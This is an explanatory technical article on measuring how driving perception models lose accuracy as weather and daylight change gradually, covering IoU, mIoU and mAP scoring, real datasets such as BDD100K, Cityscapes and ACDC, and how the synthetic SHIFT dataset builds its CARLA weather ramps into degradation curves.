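# Measuring how driving perception models degrade under gradual weather and daylight changes with synthetic data

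## What does it mean for a driving perception model to degrade?

A driving perception model is a neural network that locates things such as other cars, the road surface, buildings and sky in images from a vehicle's camera. Engineers train it on example images labeled with the correct answers. Many of the best-known collections of these images show mostly clear days. When the sun sets or fog comes in, the model still produces an answer for every image, but more of its answers are wrong. This loss of accuracy under changed conditions is called degradation. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker, 2025) attributes it to how weather and low light change the way objects look and how visible they are.

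To measure degradation, researchers test a model on labelled images from many conditions, ideally in small steps from easy to hard. They can rarely get such images from real roads, so many use synthetic data. Graphics software renders the images, with exact labels, from a virtual town where a programmer controls the weather and sun.

### Two tasks on one street

In object detection, the model outputs a list of rectangles, each with a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, including those in regions that can't be counted as objects, such as road, sky and vegetation. It does not separate individual objects, so two cars parked bumper to bumper come out as one patch of "car" pixels.

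At noon, perception models trained on clear days do well on a residential street with parked cars, a distant cyclist, a traffic sign, houses and a row of trees. Even then, the detector may miss the cyclist, who is only a few pixels tall, and the segmentation model may put the kerb slightly too far into the road.

Contrast is lower at dusk, so a detector may still place a box around each parked car but with less confidence. Detection software normally discards boxes below a preset confidence, so a car that scored 0.7 at noon and 0.3 at dusk can disappear from the output even though nothing is blocking it. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in simulated rain and fog using *SHIFT*, a synthetic driving dataset with gradual changes in weather and daylight. Most detection errors were missed objects, because confidence had fallen below the cut-off.

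The classes a model segments poorly vary with the conditions, and two models can lose the same accuracy on average while failing on different parts of the street. Houses, trees, unlit signs and sky all turn nearly black after dark, and Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) found in *ACDC* that these classes were harder to segment at night than in fog, rain or snow, even for a network trained on night images. Pedestrians were harder to segment in fog than at night, probably because fog removes contrast from figures that are already small in the image. Snow cover makes road and pavement look alike, and the network scored lowest on both classes in snow. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a segmentation model labelled a quarter of all sky pixels as building in rain, compared with 2% in fog.

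### Domains and shifts

A domain is a set of images taken under the same kind of conditions. A model trains on the source domain, usually clear daytime, and researchers test it on the target domain, where the conditions have changed. For the street above, noon is the source and midnight is the target.

Sun and colleagues distinguish between discrete and continuous shifts in driving conditions. A discrete shift is a difference between recordings that each keep their conditions fixed, such as one drive at noon and another at midnight. A continuous shift happens within a single recording, as when a drive begins in daylight and ends in the dark. Discrete shifts show how a model performs at the two endpoints but not how its accuracy changes between them. Two models could score equally at noon and equally at midnight, yet one might lose accuracy steadily from late afternoon onwards while the other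 stays accurate until the last light goes and then drops sharply. Anyone deciding when a car should stop relying on its camera needs to know which pattern its model follows.

### The scores: IoU, mIoU and mAP

Both tasks rest on intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the prediction and the correct answer share by the area they cover together. For two boxes:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

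Suppose the correct box around a car measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector outputs a box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels, the union is 12,000 pixels, and the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67.

For segmentation, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, write the same ratio in counts of pixels, added up over the whole test set:

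IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For the class "sky", true positives (TP) are sky pixels that the model labels as sky, false positives (FP) are non-sky pixels it labels as sky, and false negatives (FN) are sky pixels it labels as something else. If a test set has 1,000 sky pixels, and the model correctly labels 700 of them but also labels 100 rooftop pixels as sky, the IoU is 700 / (700 + 100 + 300) = 0.64.

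Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the plain average over the C classes:

mIoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoU_C) / C

If IoU is 0.95 for road, 0.64 for sky and 0.30 for pedestrians, mIoU is their mean, 0.63. Every class counts equally, however few pixels it fills. This keeps the large, easy road surface from hiding a failure on pedestrians, but it also lets a rare class shift the mean. In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a segmentation model that had an mIoU of 56.9% and an IoU of zero for trains. Its mean over the other eighteen classes was 60.1%.

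Detection needs a further step, since a list of boxes can err by leaving objects out or by adding boxes that match nothing. A predicted box counts as a hit if its IoU with a correct box of the same class reaches a threshold, often 0.5, and each correct box can be matched only once. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are hits. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector has found. To score a class, one sorts all its boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and adds up the precision P at each step, weighted by the gain in recall R. The result is average precision (AP), and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over the classes:

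AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_C) / C

For example, a detector might predict five boxes for four real cars. In order of confidence, the boxes are a hit, a hit, a miss, a hit and a miss. Each hit raises recall by 0.25. Precision at the three hits is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so AP = 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.69. The detector never found the fourth car, so that car adds nothing to AP. If AP for pedestrians is 0.31, mAP over the two classes is 0.50.

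The widely used scoring rules of the COCO image collection smooth the precision values and average the result over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The shifted car box above would pass at 0.65 and fail at 0.70. COCO scores are therefore lower than scores at a single threshold of 0.5, and the two are not directly comparable. AP depends on the order in which confidence ranks the boxes, not on the confidence values themselves. If dusk lowered every confidence by the same amount, AP would not change until boxes began to drop below the confidence cut-off.

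### Three real datasets

BDD100K consists of 100,000 driving videos that drivers in the United States uploaded, many from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Yu and colleagues tagged images from the videos with one of six weather conditions and one of three times of day. The dataset has about as many night videos as day videos. Every video has one frame with boxes for detection, and 10,000 videos have an image with pixel labels for segmentation.

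Cityscapes is the usual source domain for segmentation. Cordts and colleagues recorded it in 50 cities, mostly German, from spring to autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. It has 5,000 images with fine pixel labels, and 19 classes count towards the score. Scores vary even within this domain. A network they trained on it scored 4.5 points higher on images from cold days, which they attributed to the softer light of cloudy weather.

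ACDC supplies the matching target domains. Sakaridis and colleagues labelled 4,006 images from drives through Switzerland, split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, with only one of these conditions in each recording. The dataset uses the same classes as Cityscapes, so a model trained on Cityscapes can be tested on ACDC without modification.

Experiments on these datasets show that a model's score can fall because it was not trained on the conditions or because the images contain less visible detail. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on 30,000 daytime images from BDD100K. It reached an AP of 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on non-daytime images, a loss of 7 points. When they trained the same detector on 30,000 non-daytime images instead, it reached only 25.3 on non-daytime images. The change in training data recovered less than 2 of the 7 points, and much of the remaining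 loss is presumably due to the lack of visible detail.

Segmentation on ACDC shows the opposite. DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, scored 25.0 mIoU at night after training on Cityscapes and 59.2 after training on just 400 of ACDC's night images. Most of the loss here came from a lack of suitable training, but that lack may not be entirely about darkness, because the two datasets also differ in country and camera. We can't tell how much each cause contributes from a score in the target domain alone.

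### Why gradual change is hard to study on real roads

All of these comparisons involve discrete shifts, mainly because the recordings are short. A BDD100K video lasts 40 seconds, and recordings in nuScenes and Waymo Open, two other large driving datasets, last 20. The sun moves across the sky by 15 degrees an hour, so its height changes by less than a fifth of a degree during a BDD100K video. Weather can change faster than that, but Sun and colleagues describe conditions within such clips as approximately stationary. Labels are also sparse. For the image tasks, Yu and colleagues labelled only the frame at the tenth second of each video. A subset of 2,000 videos has boxes at five frames per second, which would be dense enough to follow a change if the clips contained one.

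Longer recordings would be slow to label. Cordts and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half per image for fine labels in good conditions, and labelling ACDC took 3.3 hours per image. At ACDC's rate, labelling one frame every ten seconds of a single hour-long drive into the night would take about 1,200 hours.

Annotators spend the extra time on regions that people cannot make out either. ACDC's annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the dark or foggy image and left the rest blank. They then filled in the gaps using the surrounding video and a picture of the same place on a clear day. BDD100K's annotators skipped this second step and treated night images like any others, and Sakaridis and colleagues consider the resulting pixel labels unreliable. Sakaridis and colleagues also checked all 10,000 of those images by hand and found 345 taken at night and 23 in fog.

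Researchers have to find bad weather before they can label it. Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets* describes a collection of fog, snow and rain data that took more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. Researchers also tend to keep the worst of the weather they find. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the stretches with intense fog, rain or snow. This makes the test demanding, but it discards the transitions that a study of gradual change would need.

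Researchers also can't recreate a real street scene at will. ACDC comes closest. It pairs images from each route with images from a second drive in clear daytime, matched using GPS readings. The paired images show roughly the same view, but the traffic and pedestrians are different. If a detector finds fewer cars in the foggy image, the cause may be the fog, or the cars that were there may have been further away.

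### What a simulator offers and what it leaves in doubt

In a simulator, a programmer can change only the fog and keep the street, traffic and camera the same. Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, trace this idea to FRIDA, a 2010 set of 90 rendered images that shows 18 road scenes, each once in clear air and four times in different fog. Current simulators can also render whole drives, with the sun sinking a little in every frame. Because the software places every object, it can also label the class of every pixel, including pixels too dark for a person to read. Song and colleagues note that the first synthetic images can cost more than capturing and labelling a real one, and that the savings come with volume.

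It remains doubtful whether rendered fog or darkness affects a model the way real fog or darkness does. Sun and colleagues themselves call simulation far from a perfect copy of the real world. Muralidhara and colleagues built very small networks, with about 35,000 parameters each, that could accurately tell SHIFT's daytime images from those of Cityscapes. That alone proves little about degradation, since the same networks also separated Cityscapes from ACDC without error, and both datasets contain real images.

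A model's score on simulated images does not predict its score on real ones. One segmentation network reached 83.6 mIoU when Sun and colleagues trained and tested it on simulated clear days, but 47.9 when they trained and tested it on real daytime images from BDD100K. The ranking of the models and the rough shape of their decline might still carry over. Sun and colleagues claim that both do, based on three detectors and three segmentation networks.

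## How is a gradual change of weather or daylight built into simulated data?

Sun and colleagues rendered the SHIFT dataset in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. To make fog thicken or the sun set during a drive, a script slightly adjusts a few numerical settings before each frame. The choice of settings and how fast they change determine what "rain" or "night" means in every score from the dataset. Whether SHIFT's results carry over to real roads depends partly on how these adjustments change the images.

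### CARLA's weather settings

CARLA has 13 continuous weather settings, according to *CosFly* (2026), which describes synthetic data for drone navigation made in the simulator. SHIFT varies six of them:

- Sun altitude is the sun's angle above the horizon in degrees. It is 90 when the sun is straight overhead, 0 at the horizon and negative after sunset.
- Cloudiness runs from 0 for a clear sky to 100 for full cloud cover.
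- Precipitation is the intensity of falling rain, from 0 to 100.
- Precipitation deposits, also from 0 to 100, control the puddles on the road.
- Fog density runs from 0 to 100.
- Fog distance sets how far from the camera the fog begins.

These settings are independent, so heavy rain can fall from a blue sky onto a dry road unless the programmer also raises the cloudiness and puddle settings. Sun and colleagues therefore define each kind of weather as a group of settings. Their light fog, for example, combines a fog density of 30, a fog distance of 15 and a cloudiness of 60.

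Each frame also has a severity. For weather, it is a percentage from 0% (clear) to 100% (the most extreme value CARLA allows). For time of day, it is the sun's altitude, because the amount of light at a given clock time depends on when the sun sets.

### The virtual car

The car that records SHIFT has five colour cameras, one facing forwards and two on each side at 45 and 90 degrees. A sixth camera sits 20 cm to the left of the front one for research on stereo depth. The car also carries a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and sensors for depth, position and motion. All the cameras and sensors record ten times a second, and the images are 1280 by 800 pixels.

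The drives take place in eight virtual locations. For every frame, the software exports boxes around six classes of road user (cars, trucks, buses, bicycles, motorcycles and pedestrians) and a segmentation label for every pixel, chosen from 23 Cityscapes classes.

### Fixed conditions: the discrete set

Most of SHIFT consists of 4,250 sequences in which the conditions stay fixed. Each has 500 frames, or 50 seconds of driving. Before each sequence, a script randomly chooses the time of day, the weather, the number of vehicles and the number of pedestrians.

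Each category i has a list of candidates, Hᵢ. The script first picks one candidate h from the list, with equal probability for each, and then picks one of the values that belong to it:

h ~ Uniform(Hᵢ)

θᵢ ~ Uniform(h)

θᵢ stands for the resulting settings in category i. Time of day has six candidates. For "noon", the script then chooses a sun altitude of 90, 75, 60, 45 or 30 degrees, and for "dark night" it chooses −4 or −5 degrees. Weather has nine candidates, made up of four levels of cloud, three of rain and two of fog. A map holds 50, 100 or 250 vehicles and 100, 200 or 400 pedestrians. That makes 6 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 486 combinations, with about nine sequences for each.

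Choosing each weather candidate with equal probability gives rare conditions as much data as common ones. Two of the nine candidates are fog, so about 22% of the sequences should be foggy, whereas fog is very rare in BDD100K's pixel-labelled images.

Sun and colleagues also merge the candidates into broader labels that match those of BDD100K. "Noon" and "morning or afternoon" become "daytime", and "clear" and "slightly cloudy" skies become "clear". With two of six times of day and two of nine kinds of weather, clear daytime should make up 2/6 × 2/9, or about 7%, of the sequences. The actual share seems higher. The *SHIFT Model Zoo*, a web page of models trained on the dataset, lists 20,000 clear-daytime images among 150,000 training images, or 13%. Either the released data differs from the published procedure, or "clear daytime" on that page covers more than these candidates.

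### Changing conditions: the continuous set

In another 600 SHIFT sequences, the settings for one category (time of day, cloudiness, rain or fog) change gradually, while those in the other categories stay at the values drawn for that sequence. In some additional sequences, several categories change at once.

Sun and colleagues describe progress along the change with a number t, which runs from 0 at the mildest state to 1 at the most severe. For rain and fog they fix each setting at three points: a start value x₀, an intermediate value xₘ at t = 0.2 and an end value x₁. Straight lines connect the points:

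x(t) = x₀ + (t / 0.2) × (xₘ − x₀), for t from 0 to 0.2

x(t) = xₘ + ((t − 0.2) / 0.8) × (x₁ − xₘ), for t from 0.2 to 1

Time of day and cloudiness have no intermediate value, so a single line is enough:

x(t) = x₀ + t × (x₁ − x₀)

The full recipe is short:

| Change | Setting | Start (t = 0) | Intermediate (t = 0.2) | End (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Sun altitude | 90° | none | −5° |
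| Cloudiness | Cloudiness | 0 | none | 100 |
| Rain | Cloudiness | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Rain | Precipitation | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Rain | Puddles | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Rain | Fog density | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Fog | Cloudiness | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Fog | Fog density | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Fog | Fog distance | 0 | 15 | 20 |

### Example 1: halfway into the rain

At t = 0.5, the sequence has covered (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375 of the way from the intermediate state to the end. The settings are then:

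- precipitation: 50 + 0.375 × 50 = 68.75
- cloudiness: 80 + 0.375 × 20 = 87.5
- puddles: 80 + 0.375 × 20 = 87.5
- fog density: 3 + 0.375 × 4 = 4.5

"Rain" is therefore four changes at once. If a segmentation model starts to mislabel the road at this point, the cause might be falling drops, duller light, reflections in puddles or a slight haze. Real rainstorms combine these changes too, so grouping them is reasonable for testing how a model performs in rain, but it can't show which change causes the errors. That would require going back to CARLA and raising one setting at a time.

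The intermediate state also makes the weather change faster early in the ramp than later. Precipitation reaches half its maximum in the first fifth of the ramp and rises the rest of the way over the remaining four fifths. Cloudiness rises 16 times as fast before t = 0.2 as after it. A model that loses most of its accuracy early in the sequence may do so because most of the weather change happens then.

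Light rain also differs between the two parts of the dataset. In the discrete set, a precipitation of 20 comes with a cloudiness of 70 and puddles at 60. On the continuous ramp, precipitation passes 20 at t = 0.08, when cloudiness and puddles are both only 32, so the same amount of rain falls from a brighter sky onto a drier road. Moderate and heavy rain match because the ramp uses their settings as its intermediate and end states.

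In the fog sequences, the distance at which the fog begins grows from 0 to 20 as the fog gets denser. This partly offsets the added density, so objects right in front of the car may stay clearer than expected from the density alone, while distant ones fade.

### Example 2: how much of the sunset is night?

The sun's altitude falls from 90 to −5 degrees in a straight line:

altitude = 90 − 95t

SHIFT labels sun altitudes of −2 degrees and below as "night". The sun reaches −2 degrees when t = 92/95 = 0.968, so night fills only about the last 3% of the ramp. In the discrete recipe, a third of all sequences are night sequences, because two of the six time-of-day candidates are night.

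| Label | Sun altitude | Share of the ramp | Share of discrete sequences, by the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 5° and above | 89.5% | 33% |
| Dawn or dusk | between 5° and −2° | 7.4% | 33% |
| Night | −2° and below | 3.2% | 33% |

Most of a "day to night" sequence therefore takes place in broad daylight. The sun is between 90 and 30 degrees, the range of the "noon" candidate, for 63% of the ramp. Dusk and night together take up about the last tenth.

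This may help explain a result from a 2023 competition on SHIFT's continuous sequences. In *Technical Report for ICCV 2023 Visual Continual Learning Challenge*, Sójka, Liu and colleagues (2023) plotted a segmentation model's accuracy frame by frame. Accuracy declined gradually as rain or fog set in but fell abruptly in the sequences that ended at night. They suggest that the drastic change in lighting at night is responsible. That could be right, but the ramp also compresses dusk into a few seconds, so a decline that begins only at dusk would look more abrupt than an even decline with each degree of sun altitude.

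Street lighting could add another jump. In the CARLA recordings described in *PAM-ToD* (2026), a study of how to re-render a street at another time of day, the simulator switches on street lamps and lit windows once the sun is below the horizon. If SHIFT's towns do the same, the lamps come on at t = 90/95 = 0.947. After that, the images contain patches of brightly lit road next to areas that continue to darken.

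These shares come from the published recipe, and the labels stored with the released frames could differ from it. The discrete set has a surplus of clear-daytime images, which is a reason to check the labels before relying on exact percentages.

### There and back, at three speeds

Each continuous sequence starts at one end of the ramp, reaches the other end at its midpoint and then returns. If the change runs at a constant rate, frame k of a sequence with N steps has

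t = 1 − |1 − 2k / N|

so t is 0 at the first frame, 1 in the middle and 0 again at the end. The return leg lets researchers see whether a model that has adjusted itself to darkness or fog still works once the original conditions are back. It also brings up every severity twice, on different stretches of road.

Conditions change at three speeds, depending on the length of the sequence. Sun and colleagues provide 500 sequences at the basic length (1x), 80 that are ten times as long (10x) and 20 that are a hundred times as long (100x). They divide each group equally between day to night, clear to rain, clear to fog and clear to overcast. This gives 125 sequences per type of change at 1x, 20 at 10x and five at 100x, so a result about very slow nightfall would rest on at most five sequences.

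The length of the basic sequence is less clear. Sun and colleagues give 20 seconds in the conference version of their paper and 40 seconds in the preprint. The released files suggest 40 seconds for the whole trip. Sójka and colleagues used sequences of 401 frames, which last 40 seconds at ten frames per second. The sequences used in *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update in Continually Changing Test Domains?* (2023) had about 4,000 frames each, which fits the 10x group. The 20 seconds could be the outward leg alone, but both versions of Sun and colleagues' paper also give the longest sequence as 33 minutes, which is a hundred times 20 seconds.

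With 401 frames, the sun sinks 95 degrees in 20 seconds. The real sun takes more than six hours to sink that far, even on its steepest path, so the simulated sun moves over a thousand times faster. At 100x, it still moves at least eleven times faster than the real sun. Changes in SHIFT are gradual in the sense that neighbouring frames are nearly alike, but their pace is far from natural.

At the basic speed, night (the sun at −2 degrees or lower) lasts only 13 of the 401 frames, or 1.3 seconds of video. The organisers of the 2023 challenge measured accuracy in the target domain from the 180th to the 220th frame. According to the recipe, the sun is still 4.5 degrees above the horizon at the start of that window, so about two thirds of a "night" score comes from dusk frames.

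Downloading the data at a lower frame rate leaves even fewer night images. SysCV's *SHIFT Dataset DevKit* (2022), the software for obtaining the dataset, offers single images at one frame per second and video at ten. At one frame per second, a 1x sequence would contain one or two night images. The 10x sequences, where night should last about 126 frames, and the discrete set are better for studying darkness.

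The other conditions also vary between sequences. A change from clear to fog might happen at noon on an empty road or at midnight in heavy traffic, since the time of day and the traffic stay at whatever values the script drew. This variety is useful for testing a model across many situations, but many sequences don't start in the source domain of clear daytime. That is probably why Sójka and colleagues found only six validation sequences that start and end in clear daytime. They could use only those six for their frame-by-frame analysis because the labels for the test data are not public.

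### How many sequences are there?

The preprint's total of 5,250 sequences appears to be a mistake. The same passage lists 4,250 sequences with fixed conditions and 600 with changing ones, which adds up to 4,850. The conference version also gives 4,850, as does the table of datasets in both versions.

The number of released images supports the lower figure, at least for the discrete set. The *SHIFT Model Zoo* lists 150,000 training images and 25,000 validation images. A 50-second sequence yields 50 images at one frame per second, so these would come from 3,000 training and 500 validation sequences. That would leave 750 of the 4,250 sequences for the test data, which is a plausible share.

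### Settings without units

A fog density of 90 has no direct meaning outside CARLA, and a driver or an engineer can't tell from it how far they could see. Researchers who work in CARLA also use the scale differently. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) uses densities between 20 and 40 for its foggy images, while SHIFT uses 30 for light fog and 90 for heavy fog. Two models tested in "CARLA fog" may therefore have been tested under very different conditions.

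Names for times of day also vary. In *PAM-ToD*, "morning" is a sun altitude of 2 degrees and "night" is −1 degree. Both would count as dawn or dusk in SHIFT.

A physical measure avoids this problem. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, describe a CARLA dataset whose fog levels correspond to visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Visibility here is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of the contrast it would have in clear air. They render each scene without fog and then add the fog with a standard formula for light passing through it. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera from a distance d is

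transmission = e^(−βd)

where β describes how quickly the fog weakens the light. Setting the transmission to 0.05 and solving for distance gives the visibility:

V = ln(20) / β ≈ 3 / β

A β of 0.03 per metre means a visibility of 100 metres. In that fog, a car 50 metres ahead keeps e^(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the same car keeps 5%. One could measure the visibility on a real road and look up the simulated result for the same visibility. Doing this with SHIFT's fog percentages would require a separate calibration.

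Sun altitude is the only severity in SHIFT that already has a physical unit. Doğan, Hoh and colleagues (*Towards Solar Altitude Guided Scene Illumination*, 2025) use it to control the lighting in generated driving images, and point out that it can be computed from coordinates and local time. A real recording with a GPS position and a timestamp could therefore go on the same axis as SHIFT's frames. The angle alone wouldn't determine how bright the street is, because clouds and street lamps also affect it.

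### A different street in every condition

SHIFT's discrete sequences each start from a random state, so the rainy drives show different traffic and places from the clear ones. As with ACDC's paired images, part of a difference in accuracy may come from the traffic instead of the weather. These differences should largely average out over thousands of sequences, but they add noise, especially for narrow combinations such as heavy fog on a crowded road at dusk.

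The continuous sequences have a similar weakness because the car keeps moving. At 40 km/h it covers about 220 metres in the 20 seconds of the outward leg, so the last frame shows a different street scene as well as the target conditions. A dip in accuracy halfway along might come from the fog or from a difficult junction.

A simulator can repeat the same drive under different weather and light. *ReLumix* (2025), a project on changing the lighting in videos, recorded the position and speed of every vehicle in a scene for 75 seconds, then replayed the recording under ten combinations of weather and light, drawn from a pool of 15. Doing this for 75 scenes produced more than 1.1 million frames, with the vehicles following the same paths in every version of a scene. *PAM-ToD* varies only the daylight. In its busier scenes, 40 to 60 vehicles and 40 to 55 pedestrians are in exactly the same positions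 at sun altitudes of 90, 2 and −1 degrees.

Panwar and colleagues do the same for fog. They provide 666 scenes of 20 seconds, half by day and half by night, each in clear air and at all three fog levels. Since the geometry and labels are identical across versions, any difference in a detector's score must come from the fog. The labels cover only vehicles with four or more wheels, so the dataset can't show how fog affects the detection of pedestrians or cyclists.

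These repeated drives keep the conditions fixed from the first frame to the last, whereas SHIFT changes the conditions but never repeats the street. A researcher could combine the two methods by replaying one recorded drive twice, once in clear weather and once with the fog gradually thickening, so that every foggy frame had a matching clear one. This would separate the effect of the fog from that of the junction.

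### Other simulated datasets

Older datasets offer less control over weather and daylight. SYNTHIA comes from a purpose-built simulator and provides images with segmentation labels. VIPER comes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Sun and colleagues list 184 VIPER sequences of up to ten minutes, long enough to show a change in the weather. But both datasets only distinguish between separate conditions, such as day and night or clear and rainy. For games, Sun and colleagues say this is because researchers have little access to the engine's internal controls and so can't change the rain or the sun in small steps.

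*RealDriveSim* (2025) is a dataset made with commercial software from Parallel Domain. Its sequences are set at dawn (92 sequences), in the morning, at noon, in the afternoon, at dusk (82) and at night (92). A separate part contains night, rain, fog and mixed weather at several levels of severity, which is enough to compare a model's accuracy in light and heavy rain. But each sequence has only 20 images, which leaves little room for a gradual change within it.

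SHIFT still seems to be unusual in including gradual changes. In July 2026, Panwar and colleagues compared eleven driving datasets, including their own, and marked only SHIFT as having continuous fog levels. They call the selection representative, so it may omit a lesser-known dataset with gradual changes. They also note that SHIFT never shows the same scene at several calibrated fog densities, which their work needs.

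## How is degradation measured along a gradual shift?

To measure degradation, researchers train a model on the source domain and keep its parameters fixed during the test. They group the test frames by severity, compute mAP or mIoU for each group, and plot the scores against severity to get a degradation curve.

The training images must not contain the conditions under test, or the degradation curve will partly reflect what the model has already learned about them. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) makes this a rule of its benchmark, which tests detectors on digitally distorted images.

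### A measured curve

Panwar and colleagues trained YOLOv8-m, a widely used detector, on clear frames from CARLA and tested it on the same scenes at three fog densities:

| Visibility | β per metre | mAP at IoU 0.5 | Relative drop | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0.692 | none | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 0.561 | 19% | 0.818 | 0.558 |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 0.459 | 34% | 0.775 | 0.440 |
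| 50 m | 0.060 | 0.272 | 61% | 0.689 | 0.253 |

Most of the loss comes from missed vehicles, as recall falls by 59% and precision by only 15%. Few of those vehicles are invisible, since a detector that Panwar and colleagues trained on the densest fog scored 0.647 in those conditions, recovering about nine tenths of the loss.

The shape of the curve depends on the horizontal axis. mAP falls by 0.073, then 0.085, then 0.062 per 0.01 increase in β, so the plot against β is close to a straight line. The plot of the same points against visibility steepens as visibility drops. mAP falls by 0.0016 per metre of visibility lost between 165 and 100 metres, and by 0.0037 per metre between 100 and 50.

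*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) includes early curves of this kind for six detectors and six segmentation models, tested on real images with added rain and fog. Rain ranges from 0 to 200 mm per hour, and visibility in fog goes down to 30 metres. The paper describes the effect of fog on detection as linear and that of rain as more chaotic, though a description like "linear" holds only for the axis used in the plot.

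A curve also shows the effect of only one condition at a time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combines several conditions in CARLA. In one test, a tree partly covers a stop sign in extreme weather, and detection becomes badly inconsistent from frame to frame. Separate curves for fog and sun altitude might not predict this failure.

### Why mAP needs a group of frames

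A single frame usually contains too few objects for a meaningful AP. Front-camera frames in Panwar and colleagues' dataset contain 2.26 labelled vehicles on average, and 21% contain none. If a frame contains one car and the detector outputs one box, the AP is either 0 or 1. AP for pedestrians is undefined when a frame contains no pedestrians.

Averaging per-frame scores doesn't solve the problem, because mAP ranks the boxes from all frames together. Suppose the detector finds the only car in one frame with confidence 0.9 and the only car in another with confidence 0.4. Each frame has an AP of 1. In a third, empty frame, the detector outputs a false box with confidence 0.6. That frame has no AP of its own, but its box ranks above the second car's box in the combined list, so AP for the three frames is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83.

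The same effect appears when a group mixes mild and severe conditions. False boxes from clear frames can outrank correct but less confident boxes from foggy ones, so the group's mAP may be lower than the average of the mAPs computed separately for each condition.

Segmentation is easier to score frame by frame because one image contains about a million labelled pixels. But a class that covers only a few pixels can still move the frame's mIoU by several points, so summing pixel counts over a group of frames gives a steadier score.

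### How wide should a group be?

Grouping images into broad conditions can hide a sharp fall in accuracy. *Worsening Perception* (2021) reports a detector's mAP on real images as 0.793 in good weather, 0.639 in late afternoon and 0.273 at sunset. Combining the last two sets as "low light" would give a score of about 0.46, which would hide that most of the loss came at sunset. The same detector lost little on images with light or moderate drops on the lens (0.796 to 0.730), but its mAP fell to 0.587 with heavy drops. These values are rough because each set contains only about 190 to 770 images and people sorted them by eye.

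For their experiments on adapting models, Sun and colleagues divide each of SHIFT's continuous sequences into 20 bins and combine the matching bins from all sequences. The same bins could be used to plot a degradation curve, but it would have little detail at nightfall, since 18 of the 20 bins show daylight if they cover the outward leg of a sequence. Bins spanning one degree of solar elevation near the horizon would show more of the fall in performance. They would require many sequences, because each sequence would contribute only about two frames to a bin.

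Narrow groups have noisier scores, so the right width depends on how much data there is. With rendered fog, researchers can choose the levels directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, uses ten levels and separates small, medium and large objects. It includes a control with uniform fog to check whether the curve reflects the fog's density or its pattern in the image.

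In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) edit each image with increasing amounts of fog, rain or another condition until the detector fails, then average the intensity at the first failure over all images. They argue that tests at a few fixed levels can't show how much bad weather a model tolerates. Across seven conditions, the detector Faster R-CNN first failed at an average of 71.9% of the maximum intensity, while YOLO models first failed at about 43%.

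The method compares the detector's output on an edited image with its output on the original, so the score measures how stable the output is rather than how accurate it is. A detector that calls a bus a truck in both clear air and fog would not seem to have failed.

### Neighbouring frames are nearly the same test

A car travelling at 40 km/h moves 1.1 metres between frames recorded at ten frames per second. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, and a detector that misses a distant van in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A thousand consecutive frames therefore contain much less information than a thousand frames from separate drives.

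Panwar and colleagues tested on 7,188 frames per fog level. With about 200 frames per scene from each of two cameras, these would come from only about 18 scenes.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If a group has n frames, with m from each sequence, and the results of frames within a sequence have a correlation ρ, the effective number of independent frames is

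n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 200 frames, ten from each of 20 sequences, and a correlation of 0.5, this is 200 / 5.5, or about 36.

Resampling whole sequences is a safer way to estimate uncertainty. Given 20 sequences, one draws 20 at random with replacement and recomputes the entire curve from their frames. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores at each severity gives an interval. To compare two models, one uses the same draws for both and measures the spread of the difference between their scores. The method becomes unreliable with very few sequences, such as the five per type of change at SHIFT's slowest speed.

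Researchers must also keep each sequence whole when they split data into training and test sets. If frames from one drive were in both sets, the model would be tested on streets and cars that were in its training data. Panwar and colleagues split by scene and keep the clear and foggy versions of a scene in the same set.

Resampling test data doesn't capture random variation from training, because training the same network twice can produce different parameters. The drone study trains its main model three times and reports the mean and standard deviation at every fog level.

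### Summary scores

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number to rank models. Let A₀ be the accuracy in the source domain and A_s the accuracy at severity s.

**Target accuracy** is A_s at one chosen severity, such as full night. **Relative drop** is the share of the original accuracy that has gone:

relative drop = (A₀ − A_s) / A₀

Michaelis and colleagues average over N_c types of distortion and N_s severities of each. Their **mean performance under corruption (mPC)** is

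mPC = (1 / N_c) × Σ_c (1 / N_s) × Σ_s A_c,s

where A_c,s is the accuracy under distortion c at severity s. **Relative performance under corruption (rPC)** divides this by the accuracy on undistorted images:

rPC = mPC / A₀
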